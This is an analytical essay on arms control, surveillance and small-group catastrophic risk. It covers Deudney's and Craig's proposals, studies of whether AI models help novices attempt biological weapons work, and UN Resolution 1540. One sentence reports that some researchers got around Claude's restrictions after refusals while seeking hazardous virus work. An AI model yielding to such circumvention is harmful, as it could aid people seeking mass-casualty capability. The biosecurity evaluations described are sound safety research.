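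Suppose, for illustration, that each storage site has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing enough material for a bomb. With 200 sites, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent a year. With 20 sites it is about 2 per cent. The number of sites and the quality of the guards matter more to this risk than the tonnage, because a thief needs only several kilograms. Halving every stockpile but keeping all 200 sites open would do much less than closing sites. Deudney's few fortified sites in each country would therefore help, even though they would still hold material for bombs.

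Weapons can also be stolen or sold when the state that guards them falls apart, as many feared would happen when the Soviet Union collapsed. A treaty that limits the number of warheads does not ensure that the people guarding the remaining ones are paid.

Like other material controls, this answer keeps surveillance narrow, but it does nothing about weapons that never pass through a government's stock. Princeton's announcement of a 2022 seminar by Deudney lists accessibility and distinctiveness among the ideas behind his theory of nuclear arms control. Ordinary biology supplies differ from plutonium in both respects.

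### States that police for one another

Deudney proposes uniform standards of policing and courts that anyone can use, with jurisdiction over breaches of the nuclear rules in every country. He also wants criminal law to reach every individual. By this he mainly means heads of state and officials, who would lose part of their current immunity. Terrorism is already a crime almost everywhere, so for terrorists the change would be in how well each state enforced the law.

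States can still check one another, even though a small group checks none of them. France can bargain with Japan about a cult there, even if it cannot bargain with the cult itself. But the usual threat behind an arms treaty, to respond in kind, does not work here. If one side builds extra missiles, the other can build some too, and may be safer for it. Suppose instead that a country spends $100 million a year on guarding its laboratories, which prevents $150 million in expected harm to its own people and much more to foreigners. If it retaliated against a neighbour's neglect by neglecting its own laboratories, it would save $100 million but lose $150 million, so the neighbour will not believe the threat.

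States therefore need other penalties, such as lost trade or aid, and they may need to pay for poor countries' police instead of punishing those countries. Good policing is also harder to verify than missile numbers, because satellites can count silos but can't show whether detectives follow up a report about a suspicious order for bacteria.

An agreement of this kind could make surveillance more intrusive. Governments that must prove their diligence have reason to collect more data on everyone, and some would welcome an international duty as an excuse to do so. The republican remedy would be to set a maximum for intrusion as well as a minimum for protection. Deudney's design could include both, because he wants states to amend their constitutions in parallel so that each is bound without a central enforcer. He proposes these amendments for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and applying them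 to surveillance would go beyond his proposal.

### Dividing those who do the policing

In most nuclear states one person can order a launch, which Deudney calls despotic. He wants "concurrent authorities", so that a launch needs the consent of more than one actor. The same idea could apply to surveillance. Police might need approval from a judge, a parliamentary body and an independent inspector before searching a person's messages.

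Suppose that each of the three wrongly refuses a justified search 5 per cent of the time and wrongly approves an abusive one 20 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of justified searches go ahead, but only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of abusive ones do. This is an excellent trade-off for most crimes, but it is not enough for the extreme cases in Bostrom's argument, where police must stop more than 99.99 per cent of attempts. Even if every approved search stopped an attacker, about one attacker in seven would get through because the search was refused.

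The judge, the parliamentarians and the inspector would not always judge independently. After a terrible attack, the same event may frighten all of them into approving almost anything. Needing their approval also takes time. The design is meant to slow down someone who wants to launch a missile, but the same delay helps a plotter whom the police are trying to catch. A law could let the police act at once and have the other authorities review the case within days, though the review would then come after the intrusion.

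### Craig's objection: only a monopoly of force will do

In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2018), Craig agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons and a world without government cannot safely coexist. But he thinks the solution has to be a Weberian state that would take every nuclear weapon from existing states and be powerful enough to stop any group under it from building more. He writes mostly about governments that might secretly rearm, though his 2008 essay also mentions subnational groups.

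Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and a few can decide a war, so no government will disarm unless it is certain that the others have. Craig's main evidence is from 1946, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. Craig concludes that only an authority with a monopoly of such weapons could provide that certainty.

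Craig also objects that Deudney's order would be liberal and that only the United States could lead it. Russia and China would refuse to join, as Stalin did, because they would see an American empire. A union without them would have outside enemies after all, and would need a strong, centralised military to face them. Deudney could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but that seems inconsistent with the urgency of his warnings. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to force them in, which would create the hierarchy Deudney fears. Lewis-Jones (2025) gives Craig some support in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, arguing that the liberal international order has left the threat of nuclear war unaddressed because it prioritised liberal internationalism and maintaining the nuclear order.

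Craig's case for a world state is strong when the threat is a cheating government and much weaker when it is a small group. Japan had a monopoly of force on its own territory when Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in Tokyo. Its police could have overpowered the cult, but they did not find out in time. Stopping a hidden group depends more on finding it than on superior force, and a world state would be no better at finding one than Japan was unless it also watched people more closely. It would help most in places where no government is able or willing to act.

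In reply to the problem of cheating, Deudney's 2024 chapter suggests that the fortified sites work as insurance, since a state that catches a rival cheating can rebuild its own weapons without trusting an international body to save it. Members are free to leave, and there is no central force for Washington to capture. The chapter also gives no country the leading role. Craig takes the American-led version largely from a 2012 paper by Deudney and John Ikenberry, which called for using American power to promote democracy.

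Deudney can also cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a one-party state but proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and signed treaties that cut them deeply. So an illiberal power has accepted real restraint when its leaders thought their own survival depended on it. But Gorbachev was liberalising his country at the time, both sides kept thousands of warheads, and much of that arms control has since collapsed. The example shows that partial agreements are possible across the ideological divide, but it does not resolve Craig's doubts about complete disarmament.

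The right to leave the union weakens its protection against small groups, because a state that quit could stop guarding its material or admitting monitors, and its neighbours could not lawfully hold it to its promises. If the union removed that right, it would need the power to keep members in, which would make it more like Craig's world state.

### The missing path

Takashi Inoguchi's 2008 review of Deudney's *Bounding Power* praises the book but complains that it leaves unclear how states could reach world government without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid. He raises nuclear terrorism and proliferation as test cases. States that go unpunished for acquiring the bomb encourage others to try, and he wonders who would persuade the existing nuclear powers to give up their weapons. He also thinks Deudney plays down similar ideas in the histories of non-Western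 countries, which matters for a plan that needs China's and India's consent.

The 2024 chapter sets out part of the route as a sequence of steps, from the inventory of fissile material to the fortified sites. Deudney suggests that non-nuclear states that support the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons could begin on their own by teaching the effects of nuclear war in schools and holding ceremonies in which leaders pledge to uphold the rules. They could then press the nuclear powers to join. He also suggests occasionally detonating a nuclear weapon in a remote place, with the officials who control such weapons sitting as close as is minimally safe.

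None of this explains why a nuclear power would take the harder steps, and Deudney admits that the prospects for reviving arms control look dim. But the plan can reduce the danger from small groups without succeeding completely. Accurate inventories and fewer storage sites make theft harder as soon as they are in place, even if states never eliminate their nuclear weapons. A union that replaces anarchy would provide most of its benefit only once it was complete.

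### Artificial intelligence and the two dangers

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply a similar pair of fears to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other's power in balance. On one side of the corridor is the "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes its people, and on the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

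AGI could strengthen a state's control over its people or weaken it. Governments have always had to make people visible in order to rule them, for example through birth registers and financial reports. With AGI they could analyse streams of data in real time and follow individuals far more closely. But if similar systems spread widely, individuals and non-state groups could grow strong enough to overwhelm the state's authority. The evidence for such shifts is historical. Factory work made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining. This history shows that technology can shift the balance of power between states and their people, but it gives little indication of which way AGI would shift it.

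Unlike Deudney's triangle, Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor can stay balanced if state and society grow stronger together. That works when society's strength takes the form of unions, newspapers and voters, who can hold a government back, but a lone attacker with a catastrophic weapon does not hold it back on anyone's behalf. If AI improves both police surveillance and the attacker's skills, the two gains do not cancel out, and ordinary people are more exposed to both.

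Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, including privacy-protecting technologies, and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of automated decisions. They also accept that public safety may justify limits on who can use AI to coordinate large numbers of people and machines, which plotters might do in a coup. They compare these limits to existing rules on access to dangerous technologies in advanced biotechnology.

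## What small groups can do now, with and without AI

In Bostrom's formula, the number of attackers who get through depends on c, the share of would-be mass killers who can use a catastrophic technology. States can concentrate on one another and on guarding their own arsenals if c stays tiny, but a fast rise in c would strengthen the case for watching individuals. Before AI could help, one well-funded group spent years trying to commit mass murder with biological weapons, and its record gives some idea of how small c used to be.

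### Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories

Aum Shinrikyo turned to more violent methods after it failed to gain influence through elections. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* dates the cult's first weapons laboratory to 1990. Its members began with biological weapons, making large amounts of botulinum toxin and spraying it near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. Their production methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. By 1992 they had switched to anthrax. When they released it over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died and residents complained of a foul smell, but no people were harmed.

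The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). A month later, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168. The cult's years of work on unconventional weapons had therefore produced an attack that was less deadly than one with ordinary explosives and fell far short of catastrophic capability.

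Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and infers from its failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the most detailed explanation of the failure. The study drew on long interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

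In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, explains that a properly trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, but that biological weapons take "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

In *CNS Issue Brief*, Bleek identifies only two efforts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the American anthrax letters of 2001. If Bruce Ivins sent those letters, one trained biodefence researcher succeeded where Aum, a rich cult, failed. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that skill mattered more than money. Bleek also notes that repeated failure did not deter Aum. A group that persistent would still be trying if the work became easier.

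### What written instructions leave out

Scholars call the missing skill tacit knowledge. People acquire it by practice and cannot fully write it down. A baker knows by touch when dough is ready, and a beginner with the same recipe may spoil several loaves before learning to tell. In a laboratory, it includes keeping samples free of contamination and seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy.

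Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons at George Mason University, has made the fullest argument that this skill limits who can build them. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success. A summary of her views from George Mason University (2024) adds that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into expertise in weapons. Much of the difficulty is that scientists learn from one another, which should hinder a secret cell more than a government because its members cannot ask colleagues elsewhere for help.

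She also thinks that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools call for new expertise to solve the problems they create. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs makes a similar case from history. Since the 1980s, people have warned that one new technology after another, from synthetic biology to gene editing, would let untrained people make biological weapons. The harder problems turned out to be gaining tacit knowledge and combining many kinds of scientific and engineering work.

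This record is a good reason to distrust the latest warning, but AI differs from gene editing in one important way, which is that it can answer questions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that a chatbot could guide a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help a customer repair a computer. The main disagreement is over whether this guidance can replace hands-on training.

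In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. But people with decades of practice may forget how hard the basics are for a beginner, which an experiment can measure.

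### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

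Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols or teaching. The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about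 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, so they overestimated both how often beginners would succeed and how much AI would help them.

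Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. Those who used AI more were not more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Neither completion rate can be used as a value for c, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and let people do the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end. A terrorist would have to solve all those problems and then turn a virus into a weapon. Yet more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. This result supports Jia and colleagues, while the much lower success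 rates in the later tasks support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

Modest gains in each task might also compound. If a project needed five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed little sign of this. Its pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, though that estimate also had a wide range.

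In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would about double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain for beginners. If that gain multiplied only beginner-caused outbreaks by five, the doubling would imply that beginners account for about a quarter of today's risk (if x is their share, 1 + 4x = 2), and that the rest comes from other sources, such as trained people or accidents. These are guesses about an event with almost no history, but they show that a large gain for beginners need not mean an equally large rise in total risk.

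### Newer models and trained users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Wrong advice was therefore part of what held the beginners back, and companies are correcting it. The study graded the advice but did not test whether beginners could act on it, and a beginner with perfect instructions may still contaminate the sample.

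The gains from AI are much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on several sets they beat experts. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial recalls that OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants had access to o3 when the trial began, but it did not make them as capable as virologists.

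Machines might one day supply some of the manual skill that small groups lack. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves, on three tasks that combine biology with programming. All the agents beat the median expert. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code from one of OpenAI's models correctly assembled pieces of DNA. Somebody still has to own, load and maintain the robot, which is consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about new tools. For now, this helps people who already have a laboratory.

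People with some training may gain more from AI than beginners do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates and reported the results in the 2026 system card, or safety report, for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Those with AI scored 0.64 on catastrophic scenarios, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. A plan can also look more workable on paper than it would be in a laboratory.

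Amodei writes that measurements in mid-2025 suggested his company's models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. A tripling is above the range that Hong and colleagues thought plausible, but Amodei does not describe the measurements and may be counting something different. He also believes that models without safeguards are close to being able to guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

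Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion on weaker evidence. The company had beginners write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some with its Beam model and others with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can already download. If Beam helped no more than Kimi K3, releasing it would add little risk. Reflection concludes that neither model offers beginners material help. But it admits that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the study can't rule out an effect. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, and those trials would provide much better evidence.

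### Cases of attempted misuse

Police and companies have begun to report suspicious uses of AI in biology. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on reporting by the Guardian, describes a suspected plot in India in 2025. Investigators believed that a doctor and several others had used chatbots and AI search tools to look up how to make the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

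The same article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got around the restrictions after Claude refused their requests. One group was planning experiments that could help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the requests do not prove hostile intent. Enikos's Greek summary of the *New York Times* analysis adds that some requests appeared to come from state laboratories.

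The people in these cases were mostly trained, and some may have worked for governments. They don't closely resemble the disturbed loner in Amodei's warning, but the cases are a skewed sample. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models. A loner could use an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company would notice, or make a half-hearted attempt and give up before anyone reported him.

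### Attacks on computers

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so AI has changed them sooner. Amodei writes that AI has already led attacks, some of them large-scale and some for state-sponsored espionage. An AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, as a human attacker does. Success in a hacking test is therefore better evidence of real ability than a high mark in a virology exam, although a test network may lack defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

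Cyberattacks usually do less harm than biological attacks. Amodei concentrates on biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and because defenders have some hope of keeping up with attackers if they invest enough. A software company can also patch millions of machines far more quickly than a health service can vaccinate millions of people. A country can therefore survive many successful cyberattacks, and does not need the near-perfect policing that a deadly pathogen would require.

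Attacks on power grids, water supplies or hospitals could be an exception, especially in a society that depends on a few connected systems, as Manheim warned. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably build fully autonomous cyber weapons, and that these create a credible path to catastrophe. It recommends better defences and keeping such weapons away from rogue actors. Deudney's point about leaking warheads applies here too, but stealing a cyber weapon is harder to detect because a thief can copy a program without leaving anything missing for an inspector to find.

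### Loners or governments

Amodei's main argument is that mass killing takes both ability and motive, and that until now few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a person who wants to kill strangers often lacks the discipline to learn how. If AI gave that person the skills of a trained virologist, their lack of discipline would no longer protect others.

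Suppose, for illustration, that a million people in the world have the necessary skill and that, in line with Bostrom's guess, one person in a million wants to use it for mass murder. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, the expected number of people with both the skill and the motive would be 0.1. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten worldwide, that number would be about 800.

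Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that violent people may not choose to do what AI makes possible. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. A disturbed person may also lack the patience for months of careful work. The laboratory trial lends this some support, since 25 of its 153 paid volunteers left early or missed too many sessions. Amodei replies that ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September were, and that someone with so deadly a motive has to succeed only once. He doubts that an attack would follow as soon as it became possible, but expects the risk to add up across millions of people over several years.

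Luke Kemp, a University of Cambridge scholar who studies how societies collapse, blames the current path towards collapse on large corporations and other powerful groups rather than small ones. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he calls these powerful groups "agents of doom" and lists AI, killer robots, engineered pandemics and about 10,000 nuclear weapons among the sources of global risk. The same could apply to biology, where AI amplifies expertise that already exists, according to Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London quoted by Digi24. Experts regard the use of AI by organisations that already have laboratories and staff as the more immediate risk.

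The evidence so far favours Kemp and Lentzos's view of the present. Aum had laboratories and dedicated staff but never mastered the skills that biological weapons require, and governments are better placed to bring together people who have them. The clearest gains from AI in realistic planning have also gone to people with doctorates. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist quoted by Enikos, thinks current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology. The evidence is a much weaker guide to the next few years, because the best laboratory trial used models that companies have since replaced several times.

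Amodei's view is closer to Kemp's than his warnings about loners suggest. He writes that people should probably worry "substantially more" about large, established actors who use AI to seize or hold power. One of his examples is a government that uses AI to read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it. A state that built such a system to find the rare loner would also have built the tool he fears most in the hands of the powerful.

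## How agreements between states become duties on private persons

When Aum Shinrikyo's chemists made nerve gas, Japan had no specific law against making it. The Japanese parliament passed one in April 1995, a month after the group's attack on the Tokyo subway. States can close gaps like this by agreeing on a rule that each then writes into its own law. Each state's agencies license, inspect and prosecute under that law, and an international body reviews the reports that governments send in. Terrorists do not sign these agreements, but they and their suppliers nearly always live under some country's criminal law.

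Material control can rest on an agreement between states. Suppose states agree to control a chemical that factories use in ink and that a cult could turn into mustard gas. A parliament then makes it a crime to export the chemical without a licence. Officials ask licence applicants who the buyer is and what he wants the chemical for, customs officers compare the crates with the licence, and prosecutors charge traders who lie. The government reports these rules to the international body.

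The political scientist Patrick Morgan explains in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* (2011) why such rules could help even against attackers who don't fear punishment. A nuclear plot also needs suppliers, financiers and transporters, and a shipping company or a corrupt official has a lot to lose. Morgan warns that these legal arrangements are complicated and work unevenly.

### Resolution 1540, paragraph by paragraph

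The UN Security Council adopted the broadest arrangement of this kind, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The US State Department described his network as offering "one-stop shopping" for countries that wanted nuclear weapons, according to Free Press Journal's *India Warns Against Sensitive Weapons Technology Reaching Terror-Linked Actors At UN* (2026).

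The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. This definition includes companies and universities as well as cults. It also includes a government scientist who acts without permission, as Bruce Ivins would have done if he mailed the anthrax letters.

Paragraph 1 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce effective laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, helpers and financiers.

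Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and secure weapons and "related materials" in production, use, storage and transport, and to protect them physically. States must also police their borders against smuggling and illegal brokering, and control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports. The export controls must extend to financing and to the final user. Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make these weapons and that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a state's control list.

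Paragraph 4 creates a committee of all the Council's members to report on how states carry out the resolution, and calls on states to send it a first report within six months. Paragraph 5 protects existing rights and duties under the main weapons treaties. Paragraph 6 calls on states to draw up control lists when necessary, which help customs officers identify restricted goods. Under paragraph 7, states that lack laws, experience or money can ask others for help. Paragraphs 8 to 10 call on states to strengthen the treaties, inform industry of its obligations and cooperate against trafficking. In paragraph 11, the Council says it intends to monitor progress closely and take further decisions if it needs to, but the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing.

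In the first three operative paragraphs of Resolution 1540, the Security Council "decides" what states must do, and this binds every UN member. It only "calls upon" them to report to its committee, and lawyers usually treat that phrase as a request. A government must therefore outlaw private possession of nerve gas, but it is much less clear that it must tell the committee whether it has done so.

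### Fifteen states making law for the rest

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, but Resolution 1540 bound every UN member at once. The official record of the UN Security Council (2004) shows 15 votes in favour. The UN then had 191 members, so the other 176 acquired a duty to pass criminal laws without having voted on the resolution.

As the Council negotiated the text, states and observers asked whether it was acting as a legislature, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. They also feared that the text would legitimise a few states' possession of such weapons, and asked why it left out the duty to disarm.

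The legal reply rests on the UN Charter, which every member has accepted. Chatham House, the London research institute, explains that the Council followed its own 1992 declaration in calling the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security. This allowed it to make binding rules under Chapter VII of the Charter. The Council had done something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Resolution 1373 required all states to make financing terrorism a crime. The practical reply is that a treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and the governments whose laws most needed changing could have stayed out of it.

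The final text met several of the objections. It leaves each state to legislate through its own procedures and encourages states to carry out the disarmament treaties they have joined. The Acronym Institute thought the remaining distrust might reflect dissatisfaction with the process more than with the result. The legal reply is sound, but it does not remove the grievance about unequal power. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto any later decision against itself.

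### What the reports measure

By October 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). By August 2025, the United Nations had counted 539 reports in total, about three for each reporting state in 21 years. Only two states had sent additional information in the latest reporting period.

The committee also encourages governments to write voluntary action plans, and 39 states have done so. In the year to October 2025 it received five requests for assistance, although 46 states and 20 organisations were offering it and the Council has recognised that many states need it.

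These figures count paperwork, which can look complete even when the state lacks the required laws. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed national export control laws, although the Council made such controls compulsory in 2004. Malaysia's parliament did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010, even though a factory there had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network.

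The latest comprehensive review of the resolution ended in November 2022. According to *Non-Proliferation* (2022) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the committee needed more than two months of intense negotiation after it considered the first draft, and Russia apparently worked hard to weaken the text. Members disagreed about how to refer to new technologies, about the financing of weapons programmes, and about how closely the committee should work with the Council's counter-terrorism bodies. The resulting recommendations were "fairly general". The Council then extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and ordered two more reviews, with the next due by December 2027.

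A group of experts supports the committee, but any one of the committee's 15 members can block the experts' proposals. American diplomats called these constraints self-defeating. Russia warned against letting the committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge" of states' internal affairs. As of March 2026, six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

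The committee, which checks on states' controls against terrorists, also had no chair. Council members usually choose the chairs of all their committees together, and in 2026 an unrelated dispute prevented agreement because China and Russia refused to recognise the committee on sanctions against Iran. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the country holding the Council's monthly presidency took over only the urgent tasks. On 19 August the elected and incoming members called the delay the longest in the Council's history, in Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026).

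### Which agreements have inspectors

Four weapons conventions also require states to control people within their borders. They differ most in whether anyone from outside can check.

| Agreement | What states must do about private persons | Outside inspectors | If a state fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | Prohibit and prevent the making or keeping of biological weapons anywhere under their control | None | Members can complain to the Security Council |
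| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Pass criminal laws that cover everyone on their territory and their own citizens abroad | Yes, at declared sites, including private plants | Members can suspend its rights |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980, widened in 2005) | Punish theft and smuggling, and guard material and plants | None, though experts visit on invitation | Members can seek arbitration |
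| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Punish people who hold or use radioactive material in order to kill, and prosecute or extradite suspects | None | Members can seek arbitration |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | Outlaw private possession of all three kinds of weapon, and control related materials | None | The Council can take further decisions |

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention lets each government decide which measures are necessary, so the United States could wait until May 1990 to enact its criminal statute, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A government that never passes a law under Article IV may therefore face no questions.

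The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches furthest into private business. Chemical companies report their work with listed chemicals to their governments, which declare it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the plants. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 member states had declared activities for the previous year and six had declared that they had none, according to the OPCW (2026). The system relies on companies to report their own work, and Aum would have reported nothing. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 because its government had used chemical weapons, which is far graver than failing to pass a required law.

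The nuclear conventions make it harder for a suspect to find refuge, because each member must either put him on trial or hand him over. International inspectors visit civilian nuclear sites under separate agreements, but they check whether a state is diverting material to weapons and leave security to the state.

Arms control had begun to change in this way well before 2004. During the Cold War it dealt mainly with military competition between states, but in the 1980s and 1990s measures against weapons of mass destruction began to reach into countries' domestic affairs. Some scholars call this "governmentality", Michel Foucault's term for the power that governments exercise over a population through institutions, procedures and calculations. They find the same logic in programmes that reform police forces or disarm former fighters after civil wars, because these deal with the people who use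 violence as much as with their weapons. If they are right, Resolution 1540 extended an existing trend, and the Council's innovation was to impose it on all states. It would also mean that part of arms control is now a way of policing citizens, which makes the two look less like alternatives.

### Where the chain breaks

A dealer in controlled goods responds to his chance of being punished, which depends on enforcement as well as on the law. Suppose two countries have the same law and send the same report on it to the United Nations. In both, an illegal sale would earn the dealer $200,000, a conviction would cost him $1 million, and the police detect three such sales in ten. In the first country, prosecutors win half of the detected cases, so his expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $150,000, and the sale is profitable on average. In the second, they win nine in ten, so his expected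 loss is $270,000 and the sale would lose him money on average.

Some governments cannot enforce their laws even if they want to. UNODA notes that when the Council discussed the resolution in March 2026, several members pointed to uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. Some of these countries do receive training. That same month, Uganda hosted a course for African officials on stopping illicit chemical transfers in places affected by conflict. But training does not cover customs officers' salaries, and the resolution provides no fund for them.

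Other governments can enforce the rules but choose not to. None of the agreements carries an automatic penalty for that choice, and when a state quietly neglects its export office, other states have little to complain about until something goes wrong. Sanctions or cuts in aid could put pressure on such governments, but states would have to agree on them case by case.

Private companies can fill some of the gaps. The freight company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told the committee's experts in March 2026 that it checks shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. These checks bring some control to countries whose own laws are weak. They cover every customer, including those nobody suspects, but collect far less information than searching customers' messages would. The sanctions lists contain only people whom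 some government already suspects, so a new cult with a plausible company name would pass that check.

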